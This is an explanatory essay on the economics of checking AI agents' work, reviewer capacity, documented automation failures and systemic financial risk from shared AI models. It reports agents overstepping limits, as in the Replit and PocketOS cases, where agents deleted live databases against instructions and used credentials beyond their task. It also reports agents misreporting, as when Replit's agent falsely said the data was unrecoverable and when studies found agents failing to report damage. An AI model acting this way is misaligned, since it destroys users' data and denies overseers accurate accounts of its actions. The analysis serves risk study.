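Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that firms will check AI's work less and less. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making it cheaper for AI to do a task, but checking takes human time and experience, and feedback on whether the result was right may arrive slowly. As the gap between the two costs widens, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

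If a clerk costs £18 an hour and spends ten minutes on each refund decision, each decision costs £3. A colleague's three-minute check adds 90p, less than a quarter of the £3.90 total. If an AI agent makes the decision for 3p, the same check is 97% of the total, and dropping it would cut the cost from 93p to 3p.

Whether the check is still worthwhile depends on who pays for mistakes. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, each 90p check prevents, on average, 1.6% of the cost of a mistake. If the mistake is a £120 refund to someone who wasn't entitled to it, the check saves the shop an average of £1.92. If the mistake is refusing a customer £120 they were owed, the check saves the shop nothing unless the customer complains, leaves or goes to a regulator. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms across the economy can likewise gain from unchecked AI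 while other people bear the risk.

They also expect a shortage of good reviewers. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so automating entry-level jobs cuts off the supply of future experts. Experienced staff turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. Using AI to check AI instead creates false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. In one small example, Claudius's AI boss handed out refunds as generously as Claudius did.

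This is a theory, and its weakest assumption is that the work of checking can't be reduced much. Software tests already check some of a coding agent's work in minutes, and in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, checking was faster with the best screen than with the full log. Firms also don't need to check everything.

### How much one person can check

The number of reviewers a firm needs is the number of decisions per hour, times the minutes needed to check each one, divided by 60. If an agent makes 1,000 refund decisions a day and a careful check takes three minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day can do 120 careful checks, so the firm needs more than eight reviewers. A single reviewer would have about 22 seconds per decision.

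Suppose 20 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, a careful check catches 80% of errors, and a 22-second glance catches half. The volunteers with the two quickest screens caught about half.

| How the shop checks | Reviewers | Errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, carefully | 8 or 9 | 16 |
| Every decision, at a glance | 1 | 10 |
| A random 120 decisions, carefully | 1 | 2 |
| 120 flagged exceptions, if 15 of the errors are among them | 1 | 12 |
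| 120 flagged exceptions, if the flags are no better than chance | 1 | 2 |

Briefly checking every decision would work less well in practice than the table suggests. A reviewer who refused harmless requests as often as the volunteers did would block 80 to 100 good decisions to catch 10 bad ones. The reviewer would also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person to approve five actions with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is approving out of habit, so the system that asks more often can be less safe.

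Reviewing a random sample catches few errors, but it's a good way to find errors that repeat. If the 20 errors are all late Christmas returns, a day's sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one. Once a reviewer recognises the problem, the shop can fix the agent's instructions and go back over the earlier refusals. This works for refunds because the shop can still pay them. It works poorly for payments to strangers, because the money may be gone before a reviewer finds the fraud.

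Checking only exceptions takes the least work to catch many errors, provided that something flags the right cases. The Princeton tests of agents found that an agent's own confidence is an unreliable flag. Fixed limits are more dependable, and companies already use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. But these limits flag big decisions, so they would miss a small mistake like the refused coat.

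A shop can cover some of that gap by combining the methods. If it uses 100 of its 120 daily checks on exceptions and 20 on random cases, it still has nearly a 90% chance of sampling at least one of the Christmas refusals within five working days.

It can also make each check shorter. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), AI and people scored papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. When people judged only two or three well-chosen aspects out of ten and AI judged the rest, the scores were nearly as accurate as with full human review. In the main test, the human judgements came from the same reviews that set the target scores, which probably made the scores look more accurate than they were. For refunds, the equivalent would be to ask the reviewer only whether the shop had promised the customer anything beyond its normal terms.

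The amount of checking can change with the agent's record. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, simulated several rules for deciding how much weight to give an AI's recommendation. A rule that kept adjusting the weight as evidence came in did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was always poor, a simpler rule that leaned on the firm's existing method did better. Dixon bases trust mainly on the AI's track record, not its stated confidence. The simulation has no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would check more carefully after being told that the agent had started making mistakes.

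## Reports of single firms whose automated decisions went wrong

Experiments on reviewers show how errors get past a check, and reports of real failures show how much damage those errors do and how long they can continue. Five cases are unusually well documented, but only two involve modern AI. In those two, coding agents running on language models deleted live data at Replit and PocketOS. Zillow and UnitedHealth used predictive models, and Knight Capital's trading program followed fixed rules and used no AI. The older cases are still useful for learning about limits and monitoring, which a firm needs whatever software it uses, but they don't show how often a language model makes mistakes.

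### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It had delegated the routing of orders to a program called SMARS, which split each order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The fullest account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

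Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but had few ways to catch errors that SMARS itself made. No control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. An account that collected unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the account to anything that could stop trading. The main monitoring screen relied on a person watching it, and that person had to know the limits already because the screen didn't display them.

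In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused an on/off switch that had once activated an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the function. During the 2012 update, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

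From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. The orders stopped about 45 minutes after trading began.

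Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. These unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million limit would have tripped within about a second. Other investors also got wrong prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Unlike in a market-wide crash, the trouble stayed within a limited set of stocks.

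Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control their access to markets. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases and trading limits. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

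### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes from their owners and resold them. It relied on forecasts to estimate what a house would sell for a few months later, a judgement that an experienced buyer would otherwise make. The company's published figures don't show how often staff adjusted the offers, so the purchases may not have been fully automated.

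The limits that appear in Zillow Group's accounts are capital and capacity. The company reported $3.2 billion of cash and investments at the end of September 2021 and a shortage of capacity to resell homes (Zillow Group, 2021). Such limits restrict how many houses a firm can buy, but they don't reduce the error in each price.

Zillow paid too much for houses. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected, according to Michigan Public (2021). Feedback on its pricing was also slow. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, so it was setting about three new prices for each one it tested by selling a house. Owners who are offered too little can also sell elsewhere, so a company whose forecasts are right on average will still tend to buy the houses it has overvalued.

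Zillow took months to act on the problem. It first blamed a labour shortage, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, before closing its home-buying business on 2 November. It wrote down the homes it bought in the third quarter by $304 million, or about $31,000 each. The company was then offering 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so an average pricing error of around 8% was enough to cause a write-down of that size.

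Stopping didn't end the losses, because Zillow still had about 8,200 homes under contract, according to RISMedia (2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and it cut a quarter of its staff. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes a second reason for the closure, that the business needed too much capital to be consistently profitable. The forecasts may therefore have been no worse than anyone else's, and Zillow's mistake may have been betting so much on them.

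### UnitedHealth and the length of a rehabilitation stay

The American insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict model estimates how many days of care a patient will need after an illness or injury by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and families allege that the insurer used the model to end coverage for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions and serves only as a guide to the care a patient may need.

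The surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on policy documents that promised clinical staff and physicians would make decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, a health-care publisher. However, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that internal documents set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the model's projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Under such a target, a reviewer could see that the model was wrong and still have good reason to follow it, so automation bias wouldn't be the main worry.

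The lead plaintiff in the class action is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. The family knew immediately about the decision to stop paying, but the suit came about a year and a half later.

The complaint alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients did. Many posts about the case misreport this as a 90% error rate for the model. At the alleged rates, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals and one or two reversals, and the other 998 denials would never be reviewed on appeal. The share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower than 90% if patients with strong cases are the ones who appeal, but it could still be high if the frailest patients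 are the least able to do so.

Wider figures suggest a real problem but don't measure it. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage plans denied a total of 3.2 million requests, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. It also cites federal investigators who found that plans reversed 97% of appealed denials in requests that naviHealth had processed. An insurer with numbers like these should review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

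Patients bear the alleged loss, and no court has put a figure on it. The plaintiffs also want compensation for the premiums customers paid, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August. The filing opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to use the filed-rate defence, under which courts decline to second-guess prices that a regulator has accepted.

The main change so far is in what UnitedHealth must disclose. In September 2025 a judge refused its request to begin with the question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims processes, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The court has since moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert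 evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action to September 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's earlier *Scheduling Order* (2025) had trial experts giving evidence until April 2027, so a trial is probably some way off.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. Besides writing the code, the agent could run commands on the live database, which held the application's real records.

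Lemkin had set the agent's limits through instructions in plain English. The agent deleted the live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had told it to show him every proposed change first, according to SFist (2025).

Lemkin seems to have found out quickly, since the AI Incident Database dates the event to 18 July, the day he posted screenshots of it. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he did. The lasting loss was therefore small, and Replit offered him a refund.

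Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases addresses the actual weakness, which was that the agent could delete an application's live data while still building the application. These changes are more informative than the agent's widely quoted explanation that it had "panicked", because a language model will produce a plausible reason for almost anything when asked.

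### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

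The agent was under written rules not to take destructive actions that the user hadn't requested. When a login failed, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential and, in an unrelated file, found a token that Crane had created to manage web addresses. The token also allowed its holder to delete anything in the account. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted them all in nine seconds with one command to Railway, the hosting company.

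Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data was already gone. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane's account spread widely, but he wrote it before Railway recovered the data. Railway had done so by 27 April, using off-site copies it kept for disasters, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface (API) carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

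Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Each has someone else to blame, and Abdelwahab's article also promotes Railway's own agent. But both agree that the token the agent used had much more power than its job required, and a narrower one would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had behaved the same way.

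*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the Replit and PocketOS deletions with a third, in which a coding agent destroyed an online course provider's database and its automatic backups in February 2026. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because of a copy or a rollback tool the agent couldn't reach.

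Kaya and colleagues also tested how much the choice of database matters. They gave small open models jobs that contained traps, such as clearing out old test data. With standard settings, the share of trials in which agents permanently lost protected records ranged from zero on one database system, which takes a snapshot before large deletions, to 15% on two others. The choice of model mattered about as much, with shares from 3% to 17%. More than half of these losses affected only a backup copy, and the models were far weaker than the one at PocketOS, so the percentages don't carry over to firms. In a result that does closely resemble the PocketOS case, the researchers restricted the agents' permissions but left an administrator's password in a table, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command.

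### Speed multiplied by time

The damage from a repeated error is roughly the number of wrong decisions per hour times the cost of each one times the hours until somebody stops them. Knight lost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. Zillow lost about $3.3 million a day on its third-quarter purchases, thousands of times more slowly, but it kept going for months and expected to lose more than Knight in total.

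The same calculation applies to refunds. Suppose a clerk decides 50 refund requests a day and an AI agent decides 1,000. Both overlook the shop's promise to accept late Christmas returns, which affects 2% of requests, and each wrong refusal costs a customer £120. The clerk's mistakes then cost customers £120 a day, and the agent's cost them £2,400.

| Who decides | Requests a day | Share wrongly refused | Time until noticed | Wrong refusals | Cost to customers |
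|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk | 50 | 2% | 5 days | 5 | £600 |
| Agent | 1,000 | 2% | 5 days | 100 | £12,000 |
| Agent with half the errors | 1,000 | 1% | 5 days | 50 | £6,000 |
| Agent, noticed sooner | 1,000 | 2% | 6 hours | 5 | £600 |
| Twenty clerks, one of them mistaken | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 days | 5 | £600 |

If an AI agent works round the clock at 20 times a clerk's speed, its mistakes have to be caught 20 times sooner to keep the damage the same. Finding a mistake on the first day reduces the damage much more than halving the agent's error rate.

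However, comparing one clerk with one agent is a little unfair, because the shop would need 20 clerks to do the agent's work. If each clerk made random slips at the same rate as the agent, customers would lose as much. The agent is worse here because its misunderstanding affects every case, while a clerk's usually affects only the cases that clerk handles. If the shop had trained all 20 clerks from a memo that left out the Christmas promise, they would have done the same £12,000 of damage.

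Small errors in instructions can do a lot of harm when an AI agent acts on them quickly. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes an American retailer whose employee automated customer emails with AI. An error in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. A clerk writing one email every five minutes would have needed about nine months of full-time work, leaving time for a complaint to expose the error. At an electronics company, a similar error put a flagship product on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 people ordered it. Both stories come from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, who didn't name the firms, so outsiders can't check them.

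The length of a failure should be measured until the errors stop, which can be much later than when someone notices them. Knight's staff saw the unwanted positions at the opening bell but needed most of an hour to stop the errors. For each automated system, a firm needs to know who can switch it off and what will continue afterwards, such as Zillow's obligations under contracts it had already signed.

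Firms also can't count on an agent to report the damage it does. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of reports about agents and users' files, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the reports that described its reaction. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the trials where an agent did damage, it left no usable account of its actions, mostly because it ran out of steps before writing its report.

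Costs can also mount while the agent appears to be working properly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counted 48 incidents in which coding agents caused financial losses, mostly by renting more cloud computing capacity than the job needed. The code passed its automatic checks, and the costs kept rising until someone looked at the bill.

The multiplication doesn't apply to PocketOS, because its agent made one wrong decision and the damage was complete in nine seconds. Faster detection would not have helped. The 48-hour delay gives the firm time to notice a wrong deletion before it becomes permanent. A shop could similarly hold an agent's payments to new bank accounts for a day, though perhaps only above a certain amount, since the delay would annoy some honest suppliers.

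### Why case reports can't give a failure rate

People rarely write about an agent that tidied a database correctly, so reports of failures don't show how often agents fail. Ninety failures would be alarming in a thousand jobs but remarkably good in a billion.

Counts of such reports can be misleading. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events made public between 2022 and September 2026, but only 92 were failures with no attacker involved. Among the records of generative AI systems that acted by themselves, real harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents.

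Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Most of the records about assistants come from security researchers who published a weakness before anyone exploited it, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous agents come from actual attacks and accidents. Among the accidents alone, 34 of 38 caused harm, and the share was high at every level of autonomy, presumably because people rarely report harmless accidents.

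Obvious failures are also more likely to be reported. An empty database is easy to notice, but a wrongly refused refund or an early end to someone's care looks like an ordinary decision. All five cases became public because somebody had a reason or an obligation to reveal them. The SEC investigated Knight, Zillow had to explain its losses to shareholders, patients sued UnitedHealth, and two angry founders posted online. A medium-sized private company whose purchasing agent overpays suppliers by 3% might never find out, and would have little reason to tell anyone if it did.

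### What incident databases and reporting rules could add

A database can show how failures happen even if it can't show how often. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with a widely used security test for agents, in which all 1,054 cases involve an attacker hiding instructions in data. A firm that relied only on that test would not be checking for ordinary accidents like those at Replit and PocketOS.

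The existing databases record different things. The AI Incident Database groups press and other public reports by event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks incidents and hazards through the news. The machine-written summary of its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss", though the entry is dated the day Railway recovered the data. The registry by Kumar and colleagues requires a quotation from a source for every record, but it leaves out non-generative models that decide who is eligible, so the UnitedHealth case would probably not qualify. The Zillow and Knight cases probably wouldn't either. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't describe how the safeguards performed, which is what another firm would most want to know. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that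 sells security products for agents, and the second reviewer could see the original labels while checking them.

Legal duties can reveal facts that voluntary reports omit. The public knows about Knight's 97 emails because a regulator could demand them, and the Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to open its files. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but doesn't cover a coding agent like the one at PocketOS. Disclosure rules also skew the record. Kumar and colleagues point to a database of security breaches that leans towards the kinds firms must disclose by law.

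To turn incidents into a failure rate, a firm would have to report how many decisions the system made as well as how many went wrong. It would also help to report when the error began, when somebody noticed it and when it stopped. Most firms could get this information from their logs, but they would find it harder to say who should file the report. Entrepreneur describes a Wharton survey of more than 1,000 business leaders in which about a quarter blamed a serious mistake on the employee using the agent, about a quarter on that employee's manager, and a similar share on the risk team.

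Near misses are worth collecting too, since nearly every organisation in EY's survey had seen an agent issue or a near miss within a year. Aviation has collected them for decades. NASA runs a voluntary reporting scheme for pilots and other aviation staff, and merges reports of the same event. It says the reports can't show how common a problem is, but they can reveal a confusing runway sign before it causes a crash. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes generally avoid a penalty. A firm that tells a regulator about its refund agent's errors generally has no such assurance, and in Britain it could give the CMA evidence for a fine.

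## Arguments about whether widespread delegation makes the economy fragile

Regulators can learn from near-miss reports how one firm's agent goes wrong, but no economy has yet been through a crisis in which AI agents made many of the decisions. The claim that widespread delegation makes an economy fragile therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how problems could repeat or spread. Much of that reasoning is simple arithmetic, and people disagree mainly about which numbers to use.

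### When 100 lenders share one model

Suppose 100 lenders each use their own system to decide on small-business loans. Each system has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure, such as refusing sound businesses for several weeks, and one system's failure doesn't make another's more likely. On average, two systems would fail each year. Ten or more would fail in the same year only about once in 29,000 years.

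Suppose 100 lenders each use a separate model with a 2% chance of failing in any year, and then all switch to one shared model with a 1% chance. Each lender has made a sensible choice, and the average number of failures falls from two a year to one. But the failures now happen all at once. In 99 years out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and in the other year all 100 lenders refuse the same sound businesses.

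Whether a shared model is worse than separate systems depends on how harm grows with the number of lenders that fail. A bakery that two lenders wrongly refuse can try the other 98, but a bakery that all 100 refuse may have to close. If harm rose in proportion to the number of failures, the shared model would do half as much harm as the separate systems. If harm rose with the square of that number, so that doubling the failures quadrupled the harm, the shared model would do about 17 times as much in an average year. To do no more harm than the separate systems, it would then need a failure rate of about 0.06%, about 1/34 of theirs. Harm from wrong refunds probably grows roughly in proportion, while harm from credit and payment failures probably grows more like the square.

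In practice, firms' errors are neither independent nor identical. Statisticians describe how closely they move together with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If each firm's result has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it swings around its average), the variance of the average across n firms is

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

The firms' own variances add up to nσ², and the covariances between each firm and every other add up to n(n−1)ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]. As n grows, (1−ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same.

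If 100 firms each make errors with variance σ² and those errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average error is 0.01σ². If the correlation between any two firms' errors is 0.3, the variance of the average rises to 0.307σ², about 31 times as much.

| Number of firms | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.37σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.307σ² |
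| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.3007σ² |

If the correlation between lenders is 0.3, a hundred of them spread the risk about as well as three independent lenders would, and adding another 900 hardly helps.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) find the same kind of floor using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. They conclude that watching for failures can't remove the floor, and that the way to lower it is to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, and they call fitting the theory to real data the central open problem.

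No amount of detection is enough when nobody can undo the harm, according to a proof that assumes review can't catch the action before it happens. A firm can sometimes make that assumption false. For instance, Railway made previously irreversible deletions reversible by delaying them for 48 hours.

The arithmetic is sound, but it makes separate lenders look safer than they are by assuming their errors are unrelated. Human lenders read the same news, follow the same regulations and tighten credit together when a recession looms. Suppose the shared system halves the failure rate to 1%, and the correlation between lenders' errors is only 0.3 because they give it different data and instructions. A 2% chance of failure has a variance of 0.0196 and a 1% chance has 0.0099. By the formula, the number of failures would then vary less than before if the correlation was already above about 0.15 when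 the lenders made their own decisions. The argument therefore depends on how similar firms' errors were before they delegated, which nobody seems to have measured.

Firms may also choose different systems. Gong treats variety among agents as one of the main influences on how a market behaves. But variety may not arise by itself, because a lender picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on its own loans and has no reason to prefer one that its rivals don't use. Members of the AI Consortium thought that even different models could fail together.

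### Sales that force more sales

A second argument is that one firm's forced sales can trigger sales by other firms. If each forced sale of an asset triggers m more of the same size, those trigger m², then m³, and so on. When m is below 1, each initial sale leads to a total of 1/(1−m) sales, including itself. That total is 2 at m = 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 20 at 0.95. When m is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and selling continues until something else stops it.

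Borrowed money is the usual cause. For example, funds might own £100 million of shares, bought partly with £80 million of loans, from lenders who won't let the debt exceed 80% of the shares' value. If prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth £99 million and the debt limit drops to £79.2 million. The funds then have to sell £4 million of shares to repay enough debt to meet the limit. If every £5 million of sales pushes the price down by another 1%, it forces another £4 million of sales, so m is 0.8. An outsider's sale of £5 million then leads to about £25 million of selling in total.

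If 20% more money follows the same rule, each 1% fall forces £4.8 million of sales, so m rises to 0.96 and the multiplier jumps from 5 to 25. With 25% more money, m reaches 1 and the multiplier becomes infinite. A modest rise in the number of investors who react alike can therefore turn an ordinary fall into a crash, with little sign beforehand that the market is vulnerable.

Breeden warned in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the ones their owners set. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a related warning Jonathan Hall gave in November, that agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, which is the willingness of traders to buy when others want to sell. If the usual buyers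 withdraw, each sale pushes the price down further and m goes up.

According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall told MPs in October 2025 that AI in financial markets posed no systemic risk at that point, but named herding as something to watch. The 2026 warning is about what agents could do, so he hasn't necessarily changed his mind.

This can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 notes that many hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in government bonds. When some of them cut their borrowing, they contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The effect on other markets was limited and the market for UK government bonds kept working well, so m was presumably some way below 1 in that case.

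One reply is that machines don't panic. An agent with spare cash and a long horizon could buy while frightened people sell, which would lower m. Cook (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, says in the speech *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability* that generative AI in trading could either increase or decrease stability. But the funds in the example sell because their loan contracts require it, so a calm agent would have to sell too, probably faster. The reply applies much better to investors who haven't borrowed.

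Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall, are a better answer. A pause keeps one round of selling from immediately setting off the next and gives buyers time to arrive. But a fund that still owes money during the pause may sell something else in a market that is open.

### Bank runs that take minutes

In a bank run, customers withdraw money because they fear the bank will fail, and the withdrawals can make it fail. In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, speaking for himself, argued that AI agents could make runs much faster.

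Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the speech, explains his reasoning. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves. An agent could notice that another account pays more interest, or that a bank looks unstable, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, the bank could run out of cash before it could raise more or a regulator could step in.

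Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits, keeps £2 billion in cash and has lent out the rest as mortgages. It needs four hours to raise more cash by pledging the mortgages to the central bank. If worried customers withdraw £200 million an hour on their phones, the cash lasts ten hours, which is long enough. If 200,000 customers' AI agents each move £10,000 in the first ten minutes, the cash is gone and the bank can't pay the next customer, even if it owns more than it owes.

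More accurate agents wouldn't fix this, because nobody in the example has made a mistake. When a bank may run short of cash, customers who withdraw early get their money, so each of them is right to do so. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee also thinks faster movements of deposits and investments could cause trouble even if every system does what its owner intended.

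Deposit insurance weakens the argument a good deal. A household with all its savings below the insured limit gains nothing by joining a run, and an agent that knows the limit may be less likely to withdraw than a person who has just seen a rumour online. Insurance does less for a company with £5 million in its account. Agents might also move insured money for a slightly better interest rate, which would make deposits less dependable even at a healthy bank.

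Banks can limit agents too, and according to Business Quarter, some institutions restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. Breeden said in June that consumers had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and still made the purchases themselves. Barr said, without giving figures, that large banks already see agents trying to act in customers' accounts and can't check whether the agents are genuine or the customers agreed. He wants strict authentication, proof of consent for each specific action, and technical limits on what an agent can do. Checking consent for each action would also slow a bank run, unless customers approved every request in advance.

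### When the shared supplier stops working

A shared model can also stop working altogether. Everyone notices this at once, unlike the lenders' shared error, but the firms have lost the system they relied on. Breeden thinks authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than they used to. The *Financial Stability Report* also describes common technologies and providers as tying financial firms more closely together. Before the current agents existed, in November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had already listed dependence on a few service providers and correlated markets among the main risks from AI.

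Customers can protect themselves with a second supplier. If each supplier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the two fail independently, both are down together for only about 32 seconds a year. The protection mostly disappears if both suppliers run on the same cloud or if the firm, like most in the British survey, hasn't tested its exit plan. However, a large supplier may be far more reliable than anything a small firm could run itself, so leaving the big suppliers could mean more outages overall.

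Shared suppliers are also more attractive to attackers. Suppose it costs £1 million to find a way to hijack a particular agent, and the attacker can then take £50,000 from each firm that uses it. The attack would lose money if 10 firms used the agent but bring in £5 million if 100 did. Nagaraj and Lee argue on this basis that the worst-case loss grows with the number of firms using one model, as long as the attacker's costs don't grow too.

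They add a contagion effect that works like the forced sales. A compromised agent can pass its fault to agents it deals with at other firms. The fault dies out if the density of connections is below a certain level, but can reach much of the network if it is above that level. Splitting the network into separate segments helps, but it helps less if a compromised agent can also persuade others to act, because the fault then has a second way to spread.

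A firm that loses its AI supplier may also have lost the staff who could take over. Suppose a shop's agent decides 1,000 refunds a day, work that once needed 20 clerks, and the shop has kept two of them. If the agent is down for five days, the two clerks can handle only 100 requests a day, and a backlog of 4,500 builds up. This is a nuisance, but the agent can clear the backlog quickly when it returns. A supplier waiting to be paid or a pharmacy waiting for stock can't always wait five days.

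If one shop loses its AI agent, it could hire temporary staff. But if 100 shops lose the same agent at the same time, they would all call the same staffing agencies, and the available people may not have done the job for years. Catalini and colleagues expect people who can do the job to become scarcer anyway.

A sensible reply is that a firm doesn't need all 20 clerks back. During the outage, a fixed rule could pay every refund under £50, a second agent could take the simple cases, and two clerks could handle others if they had kept their skills by deciding some requests every week. Breeden raises two larger possibilities for banks, as questions rather than proposals. One institution could take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme allows. Key firms could also be required to have completely separate backup systems, or to be able to rebuild their core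 systems quickly from empty machines. The first option would help little if both banks depended on the failed supplier.

### Why firms may delegate faster than is good for everyone

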